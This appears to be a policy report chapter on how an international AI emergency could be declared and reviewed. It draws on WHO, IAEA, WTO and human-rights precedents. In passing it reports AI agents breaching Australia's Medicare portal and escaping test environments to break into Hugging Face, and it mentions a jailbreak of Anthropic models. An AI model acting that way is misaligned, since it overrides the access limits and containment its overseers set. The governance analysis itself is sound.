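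A government can also report a listed disease under another name. In recent years Ethiopia and Sudan have described outbreaks that outside experts believed to be cholera as "acute watery diarrhoea". The choice of term is nominally a medical question, but a trade ministry may have an interest in it. A list thus moves the political argument from the international body, which at least has a committee and minutes, to a national ministry, where outsiders see very little.

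Several people may have to approve a report before it leaves a country. In a study for WHO, *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) interviewed 29 of the national offices that report to it, then surveyed 133 online between October 2009 and February 2010. Fifty-one of the surveyed offices, 40% of those that answered the question, needed clearance from two or three people or other offices before they could notify WHO. In interviews, officials said this made delays inevitable, although 89% of the offices surveyed considered the 24-hour deadline reasonable.

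A second signature is not necessarily political, since a senior doctor may catch a mistake. But it gives a minister a chance to stop a report, and the rule applies to a case of polio as much as to an unexplained illness. The survey also asked what worried the offices about talking to WHO early:

- 28% feared unnecessary media attention.
- 25% feared raising needless alarm in their own government.
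- 18% feared unnecessary restrictions on trade or travel.
- 42% had none of the worries listed.

These figures probably understate the worries, because WHO commissioned the survey and the offices were answering questions about their duties to it. Still, the large share without such worries suggests that concealment is not the usual response to an outbreak. It is likely to matter most in the few cases where reporting would have severe consequences for the country.

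### When the developer has the evidence

A developer would often hold the only proof of an AI emergency while having the most to lose from a declaration. Even if it told its government that thieves had copied a leading model's weights, intelligence agencies might prefer to watch the thieves without alerting them. The national office that deals with the international body would learn of the theft only after that, and would presumably need clearance from several ministries to report it. Australia waited months to hear that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal, even though OpenAI had no international emergency declaration to fear.

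The health offices had better access to evidence than an AI office would. In the survey by Anema and colleagues, 95% of the offices had access to data on new strains of influenza, but only 29% could get data on radioactive spills, and 17% received surveillance data from national security agencies. Their access was weakest where the evidence lay outside hospitals. From the start, an AI office's evidence would be held by private companies and secret services, which do not routinely report to health ministries or similar bodies.

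WHO officials hesitated to anger Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, which are among the poorest countries in the world, whereas the home government of a leading AI developer would usually be the United States or China. Officials would have far more reason to delay for the sake of good relations, and refusing to declare an emergency could easily become normal for incidents at the largest companies.

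False declarations may be more tempting in AI than in health. Few governments gain anything from a false report of Ebola in a neighbouring country, but a false declaration against a rival country's model could help a government's own companies win that model's customers. The record of health declarations is therefore a poor guide to this risk in AI.

A closed list would make this harder but not impossible. The government alarmed by a cheap foreign model could claim the model's makers had stolen an American company's weights, and say its evidence was too secret to show. That claim would match the first entry on the hypothetical list, and the international body would have to decide whom to believe. Under a general test, the same government would not need to allege theft.

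The choice between a list and a general test may matter less than the kind of evidence each trigger needs. Only the developer can easily confirm a theft, a dangerous test result or a model that ignored its operators. If an attack shuts down hospitals abroad, or AI agents buy up the world's wheat, the victims have their own records, which their governments can present without anyone's permission. A trigger based on effects is therefore harder for the developer's government to suppress, though it also works later. For incidents that only the developer can easily confirm, independent security researchers, employees willing to speak out and rival companies could supply some evidence, much as newspapers and laboratories tell WHO about outbreaks that governments have not reported.

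### Graded alerts

Several reformers want to replace the yes-or-no declaration with graded levels, so that an official who is unsure or under pressure has an option between silence and full alarm. An expert panel suggested an intermediate level in 2015, after the West African Ebola epidemic, and another review supported it the following year, but WHO's later plans left it out. WHO's divided emergency committee revived the idea during COVID-19, when it criticized the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision.

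Siedner and colleagues proposed graduated emergencies, ranging from a dangerous local outbreak to a clear global threat. In *The when is less important than the what*, Fan, Cash and colleagues (2023) call for a scale based on measurements, like those for hurricanes and earthquakes. It would account for how a disease spreads, whether people without symptoms pass it on, and how much scientists still do not know. They argue that the present system gives the public only two messages, to ignore an outbreak or to panic, and that an objective scale would be more transparent.

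An intermediate alert level might have helped in January 2020, when half the committee thought the outbreak was already an emergency and the other half thought it was too early to declare one. They could perhaps have agreed on an intermediate alert a week before the declaration. The benefit is less clear in Congo, where the committee might have chosen the middle level in October 2018 and stayed there for nine months, satisfied that it had done something. An official under pressure would also find a lower level a convenient compromise with a government that wanted no declaration.

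Critics doubt that anyone would act on a lower alert. A review committee concluded in 2021 that it would have few practical advantages and would not solve the problem of inaction. Zhang and Guo agree, and point out that WHO already posts warnings to governments on a restricted website and publishes outbreak news for the public. They also reject regional emergencies, which they think would split the response and weaken countries' duty to help those outside their own region. Governments debated several lower tiers, including a traffic-light system, but in 2024 adopted only the higher "pandemic emergency".

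Experience mostly supports the critics. On 24 July 2014, two weeks before the formal declaration, WHO raised the West African Ebola epidemic to the highest grade on its own internal scale, but this drew less attention than the declaration did. Even after the declaration, the United States took six weeks to commit $750 million and plan to send 3,000 troops, while cases rose from about 1,100 to more than 6,500. In 2020 most countries substantially increased their response only after Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, although the word had no force under the regulations. People seem to respond to the most alarming label available, and a scale would add several weaker labels for them to disregard before the strongest one was used.

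The answer may be to attach practical support to each alert level. *From PHEIC to PHECs*, a 2026 article on Africa's own system of health emergencies, suggests that lower alerts from Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, should allow the release of some money and technical help before a full declaration. That would address the complaint that a lower alert changes nothing, provided the money had been raised beforehand.

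For AI, a scale based on measurements looks out of reach for now. Meteorologists can measure a hurricane's wind speed, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a stolen model is. Even the eight-gate framework's own scoring of the harm from Grok's images was inconsistent. Governments would dispute the level as readily as they dispute whether an event is extraordinary, and they would have several boundaries to argue over instead of one.

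Declaration levels with different consequences would be easier to use. The lowest could require a developer to give the international body its logs and answer questions within a day, without any public finding that an emergency existed. This would do little damage to the company, so its government would have less reason to resist, and the body would get the evidence it needs to decide on stronger measures. The government could still refuse to let the logs leave the country, but it would have to refuse openly, in response to a specific request, whereas today a company can say nothing.

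## Who should declare an AI emergency, and who should review it

Under either a closed list or a general test, somebody has to request the developer's logs and then decide whether to publicly declare an emergency. Chatham House observes that in past crises authority tended to concentrate in a few hands for a short time. Decisions came quickly when others accepted that authority as legitimate, but the response stalled or broke up when they disputed it.

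There are four main candidates. Nobody has declared an international AI emergency, so the ratings below are judgements by analogy, mostly with health, nuclear and security law.

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official advised by experts | Days | Good, if the experts are well chosen | Rests on consent that states gave earlier | High, and all on one person |
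| Standing technical agency | Hours to days | Best | Depends on which states join | Moderate, through budgets and access to data |
| Vote of states | Days to years | Weak | Strong for a wide vote, weaker where a few hold vetoes | Governments vote their interests |
| Each state for itself | Hours | Varies enormously | Strong at home, weak abroad | Domestic politics and local companies |

### One official advised by experts

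Governments gave this power to the WHO Director-General in 2005 without much enthusiasm. Whelan recalls that the health rules could work only if an international entity "reasonably free from political interference" had the main say on when an emergency existed. The Director-General was the only realistic candidate. Some delegations resisted at first, and governments wanted to be sure that the Director-General would take wide advice and use the power prudently, because a declaration could harm them. The duties to consult the affected state and the Emergency Committee partly address that concern.

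Whelan thinks it helped that governments regarded WHO as a technical forum, outside the usual scrutiny of foreign policy. In December 2004, midway through the talks, a panel advising the UN Secretary-General suggested a role for the Security Council in suspicious or overwhelming outbreaks. The Council could send its own experts and compel governments to comply. This was a problem for negotiators trying to persuade more than 190 countries to sign up voluntarily, and their side had to explain to officials in New York why the proposal was sensitive.

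It would be hard to repeat this bargain for AI. WHO was 57 years old in 2005 and had long experience of fighting outbreaks. No AI organisation has a comparable record, so an AI official would get the power before earning the trust. Whelan also doubts that governments could have united in the same way over a specific emergency, because it may be harder to unite against a real and present threat than against "the fear of the unknown". Chatham House, by contrast, expects progress to come after a disaster. Both could be right, since the health talks succeeded two years after SARS, when governments remembered the outbreak well but no longer had to argue about how to handle it.

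The dispute over the Director-General's power has continued ever since. Under the amended health rules, the Director-General's recommendations are still only advice. Some governments proposed deleting the word "non-binding" during the negotiations, but it stayed in. The United States still rejected the amended rules in July 2025, wrongly claiming that they would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. Its objection shows that mild consequences do little to reassure a government concerned about its sovereignty, since it may expect them to grow.

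The Director-General also needs the votes of member governments to win a second five-year term, and WHO depends heavily on voluntary contributions. Drafters of an AI treaty could reduce this pressure with a non-renewable term for the official who declares emergencies and a budget agreed years ahead. Even so, presidents and chief executives would know which person to pressure.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) names the IHR Emergency Committee as a model for joint responses to extreme AI risks. These responses include suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of models and freezing financial flows. Neither the committee nor the Director-General can do any of these things. Governments let the Director-General advise them about travel, but they might well refuse to give one official the power to freeze their banks' payments.

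### A standing technical agency

A permanent agency with its own engineers would understand an AI incident better than a diplomat or a minister. Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. The agency would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their regulators, and give them a trusted place to exchange information on frontier risks. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states could start it, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". Chesterman and Hall regard the United States and China as indispensable in the long run but would not delay the start for them.

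They do not propose that the agency declare emergencies, though its work would produce much of the evidence for a declaration. A coalition is also better suited to producing that evidence than to declaring an emergency. Thirty countries can agree among themselves on how to test a model, but if they declared an emergency over an American model, the US government could ignore it.

The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 shows that a new technical body can help manage an emergency. The attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. According to Chatham House, Britain's recently created National Cyber Security Centre was able to coordinate the national response because people respected its technical knowledge. Even so, some hospital trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them early enough, and an independent researcher stopped the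 attack that evening by buying a domain name.

The UN's scientific panel on AI works more slowly. As the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the panel published an account of how OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That was about two months after the breach, which is fast for a UN report but too slow to help in an emergency.

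Most proposals for an agency use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends such an agency as one of four institutions, but accepts that governments will not create it immediately and suggests smaller steps first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects objections to copying the IAEA, including that AI develops faster than institutions can respond and that governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

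The IAEA's division of labour may be a more useful model than the agency as a whole. Its inspectors establish facts, and a board of 35 governments votes on what follows from them. This spares the inspectors political judgements, but it can be very slow. An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant in August 2002. The board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, with 12 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council the following February.

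Truby thinks governments can manage without "new, complicated institutions". They would agree on triggers, name coordinators and set up fast channels, much as police forces already have 24-hour contact points for cybercrime. His second op-ed looks to the UN to back the arrangement. Such a system could be ready years before a new agency, and the UN has the widest membership of any organisation. But a coordinator without engineers would have to rely on what the developer told her.

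### A vote of states

A vote gives a declaration open political backing, and a decision of the Security Council can bind every UN member. On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired it, argued that AI spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring it within the Council's responsibilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador called for cooperation and equal attention to development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua's Chinese service).

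So two of the five members with a veto had said publicly that they did not want international control before anyone had proposed declaring an emergency. Other Council members are more enthusiastic, but few have a veto. According to the Stimson Center, four members issued a joint statement on AI and security at the end of 2025. Of these, only France has a veto.

The General Assembly has no vetoes and can move quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and vetoed a Security Council resolution, the Council called the Assembly into emergency session by a procedural vote, which no member can veto. On 2 March, six days after the invasion, 141 states voted to condemn it. In the wheat crisis, six days would be late but still useful. But the Assembly can only make recommendations. A software failure is also much harder to understand than an invasion, so many delegates voting on an AI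 emergency would rely on a briefing from one side or the other.

### Each state for itself

The United States opposes giving the power to any international body. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and would watch the technology through its own Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The same month, his officials planned to ask the G20 countries not to set up any new AI institutions, as Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The United States had already argued at the UN in 2025 that countries should keep control of their own AI policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

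CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces the reasons to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which objected to "burdensome regulations", cultural agendas at odds with American values, and growing Chinese influence in international bodies. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, offered "innovation sovereignty" as the alternative in June 2026. The term means partnerships among free-market economies that help each country contribute to new technology.

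There are good arguments for leaving emergencies to states beyond those in these statements. Only governments have police, regulators and courts that can make a company switch off a model, so an international declaration would need a government to carry it out. National officials can see secret intelligence that no government would share with an international body. They also answer to voters and judges, while an international official who answers to a hundred or more governments may in practice answer to none. Other countries can decline to follow a national official's mistake, but a mistaken worldwide order would affect everyone. And a government that fears a rival has good reason not to create an office that the rival might one day control.

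An American court ruling gives this argument some support. In March 2026 the Pentagon used an open-ended security power to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. In August a federal judge found that the label rested on no credible threat and was retaliation for public criticism (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). The judge wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" does not give the government a blank check (Dent 2026, *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*).

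China has done more than most countries to plan for domestic AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases as something to monitor and prevent. A Chinese standards committee then issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services that define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, point out that China's rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security, and do much less to prevent catastrophes. Still, Chinese officials would start an AI emergency with a plan and defined terms for describing it, which most governments lack.

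China does not share the American view, though. It is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, but neither quoted passage defines an incident. Supporters of national control can fairly cite the channel as proof that rivals can warn each other without an agency between them, but it doesn't help the other 190 or so countries.

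Their difficulty became obvious in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon researchers reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards. According to Anthropic, the department's letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days. When the order had been only partly lifted, Fortune (2026) reported that no outsiders knew what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

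The order was in effect an international shutdown decided by one government alone. Foreign hospitals or banks that relied on the models had no vote, no hearing and no right to an explanation. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with proper emergency powers, protection against capture, and a path to mutual recognition with allies, but he does not propose an international body. The agency would improve American decisions without giving anyone abroad a say in them.

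National control also works badly for a government harmed by a foreign model it cannot reach. Australia could not have switched off the OpenAI agent that entered its Medicare portal, and it learned of the breach only months later. The argument for national control is strongest for measures, which governments must carry out anyway, and much weaker for notification and declaration, which exist to inform and involve countries that do not have the model on their territory.

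### Checks before a declaration

Whoever declares the emergency, others can review the decision before it takes effect, while it lasts or afterwards. The mildest check beforehand is a committee opinion that the official must ask for but need not follow, as with mpox in 2022. But the opinion puts the arguments on record, so a later reviewer can compare the official's reasons with the experts'.

A second vote is a stronger check but takes time. Two arms control treaties arrange such a vote differently. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, an inspection would go ahead only if 30 of 51 council members voted for it, normally within 96 hours.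 If the members cannot agree, the inspection goes ahead under the first treaty but not under the second.

For AI, the chemical rule would suit events on a list. An official could immediately declare an emergency over a stolen model, and only a large majority could stop her. The nuclear rule would suit events under a general clause, where governments worry more about overreach. Neither rule has much of a track record. There is no public record of a state demanding a chemical inspection of this kind, perhaps because doing so amounts to an accusation.

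### Expiry and renewal

An emergency declaration that expires has to be justified again before it is renewed. How well this works depends on who must agree to the renewal, since an official who can renew her own declaration usually will. South Africa's constitution has one of the strictest schemes. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60%. The courts can rule on whether each declaration and extension is valid.

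When COVID-19 arrived, the South African government declared a "state of disaster" rather than a state of emergency. It did so under an ordinary law that let a minister renew the declaration month by month, and kept it in force for two years. If an AI treaty had strict renewal rules, governments would similarly have an incentive to act through the Security Council or export controls, which have no such rules. The treaty could discourage this a little by requiring members to report any measure they take against a foreign model, whatever law they use.

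Vetoes make the default even more important. The Security Council's sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so during the 1990s the United States and Britain could keep them in place by refusing to lift them. The Council's permission to send aid into north-west Syria had to be renewed regularly, and Russia ended it with a veto in July 2023. If an AI council had vetoes, any one major power could prolong an emergency that had no expiry date, or end one that did by vetoing its renewal. Expiry is the safer default for binding orders, although it would let the home government of a dangerous model's developer wait for the orders to lapse. Renewal by a large majority without a veto would avoid both problems, if the major powers accepted it.

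The thirty-day limit in the draft agreement on superintelligence would have made no difference to the American order in June, which lasted 18 days. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Public access to Fable 5 returned a week later. For shutdown orders, a reviewer would have to look at the evidence within two or three days, even if only to check whether there was any.

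### What judges do with the word "emergency"

Judges have reviewed open-ended standards for more than sixty years, usually with a good deal of deference, though critics often say that no court could apply them.

The European Convention on Human Rights lets a government suspend some rights in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". In July 1957, after a series of attacks by the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the Irish government brought in detention without trial and held a suspected member, Gerard Lawless, for five months. In *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights held that it was for the Court to decide whether the Convention's condition had been met. It defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. The Court found that the government could "reasonably" conclude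 that an emergency existed because a secret army was operating in Ireland, its attacks across the border endangered relations with the United Kingdom, and the violence had increased alarmingly since the previous autumn.

So the Court defined the words itself but gave the government leeway in applying them. It then considered separately whether detention was strictly necessary. Parliament could cancel the power at any time and a commission reviewed individual cases, and these checks during the emergency made the judges more willing to trust the government afterwards.

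Deference to governments has limits. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before they reached the Court, heard the evidence and found that there had been no public emergency. Greece left the Council of Europe in December 1969 rather than face expulsion. In 2009 the Court accepted that Britain had faced an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but ruled against Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects because British suspects who posed the same danger stayed free. Governments have lost more often over the measures they took than over whether an emergency existed.

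A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel reached a similar position in 2019 in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. WTO rules let a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". Ukraine had complained about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that only Russia could judge its own security, and the United States supported that reading. The panel disagreed. It held that the words "it considers" let the state largely judge whether a measure is necessary, but that whether an emergency exists is an objective fact, which a panel can determine.

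The panel found that an emergency had existed between Russia and Ukraine since 2014, and Russia won. In reviewing Russia's restrictions, it asked only whether Russia was acting in good faith and whether the restrictions could plausibly be related to the security interest. It also said that a state must explain its security interest more fully the further the situation is from armed conflict. This rule would be useful for AI, since a state would have to explain little if a model were attacking hospitals, and a great deal if it were alarmed by a rival's cheap model.

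In December 2022, WTO panels found that a worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency in international relations, and ruled against American tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had not had enough members to hear a case since 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, so the rulings never took effect. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* recommends the WTO's dispute settlement system as a model of clear rules and transparent procedure. The system was such a model for many years, but any AI tribunal would also depend on major powers continuing to fill its seats.

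Courts are also slow. Lawless waited nearly four years for his judgment, and Ukraine waited more than two and a half for its ruling. Courts can therefore discourage future abuses but do little about a current one.

### Evidence that a reviewer cannot see

In an AI case, the proof will often be in a developer's logs or an intelligence agency's files. The UN's scientific panel found that companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, according to UN News (2026). According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested at the Security Council in September making companies share full records of what their agents do. At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and shared reporting. If Delangue's rule had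 existed in June, a reviewer could have compared the government's claim about Fable 5 with the records of the jailbreak.

International law has several ways to handle secret evidence, and the most direct is to show it to someone trustworthy. The Security Council freezes the assets of people it links to al-Qaeda, and for years those people could not find out why. In 2008 the European Union's top court struck down the freeze on a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, as it applied in Europe, because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The Council later appointed an ombudsperson, who hears each appeal and sees classified material if the government that holds it agrees. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council. An AI treaty could use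 the same arrangement for developers' secrets, with one or two engineers with security clearance in the ombudsperson's role.

In Britain's terrorism cases, a security-cleared lawyer argued for the suspect but could not discuss the secret evidence with him. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights accepted this only where the suspect knew enough about the allegations to answer them. Anthropic said it lacked even that much information in June. A minimum rule for AI orders might require that the developer receive the technical claim against its model, even if nobody else does, because its staff are usually best able to show that the claim is wrong.

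A tribunal can draw inferences from the evidence it has when nobody will hand over the rest. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than forty sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice held that a state without access to another's territory may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, and found that Albania must have known about the minefield. Outsiders similarly cannot look inside an AI developer's servers. If a company refused to produce logs that it must have, a reviewer could treat the victims' records as enough.

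### Checking a fact or judging a judgement

Under a closed list, the reviewer checks whether the listed event happened, for example whether somebody copied the weights or whether an AI system carried out the attack on a hospital. These questions have right or wrong answers, and a second engineer with the same logs can answer them equally well, so the official who declared the emergency deserves no special deference. Some entries still need judgement, such as whether operators could "readily" stop a system, but the reviewer's task is fairly narrow.

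Under a general test, the reviewer has to decide whether an official could reasonably have called an event extraordinary and its cross-border risk serious. Reasonable people could disagree about that, so, like the judges in *Lawless*, she will probably settle what the words mean, check that some facts support the finding, and defer to the official on close calls. She can be much stricter about procedure, checking whether the official consulted the committee and gave reasons for each part of the test, and whether each measure is connected to the danger.

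For AI, a closed list often makes review harder, because outsiders can rarely confirm a listed event such as a theft of model weights. Under a general test, a reviewer can often work from public evidence. In *Traffic in Transit*, Russia would not describe the emergency in any detail, so the panel relied on UN resolutions and on the sanctions that other countries had imposed. A list allows stricter review if the reviewer has access to the evidence, but it may allow almost none otherwise.

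A list has a clear advantage when the official refuses to declare. If the list obliges her to declare an emergency when a frontier model is stolen, a state harmed by her refusal can ask a tribunal to find that the theft took place. A general test would leave her free to say that the event was serious but not extraordinary, and a deferential tribunal would have little reason to overrule her. If a state disagrees with WHO about the health rules, the dispute goes to the Health Assembly, not a court.

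Independent inquiries have reviewed WHO's delays. A panel that WHO appointed after the West African Ebola epidemic criticised its slow response, and another panel concluded in May 2021 that WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency a week earlier, on 22 January 2020. Both panels had access to documents and staff that outsiders did not. An AI agreement could require such an inquiry after every declaration and, if a few affected states requested it, after a refusal to declare an emergency. It would also have to require developers to keep their logs until the inquiry was over.
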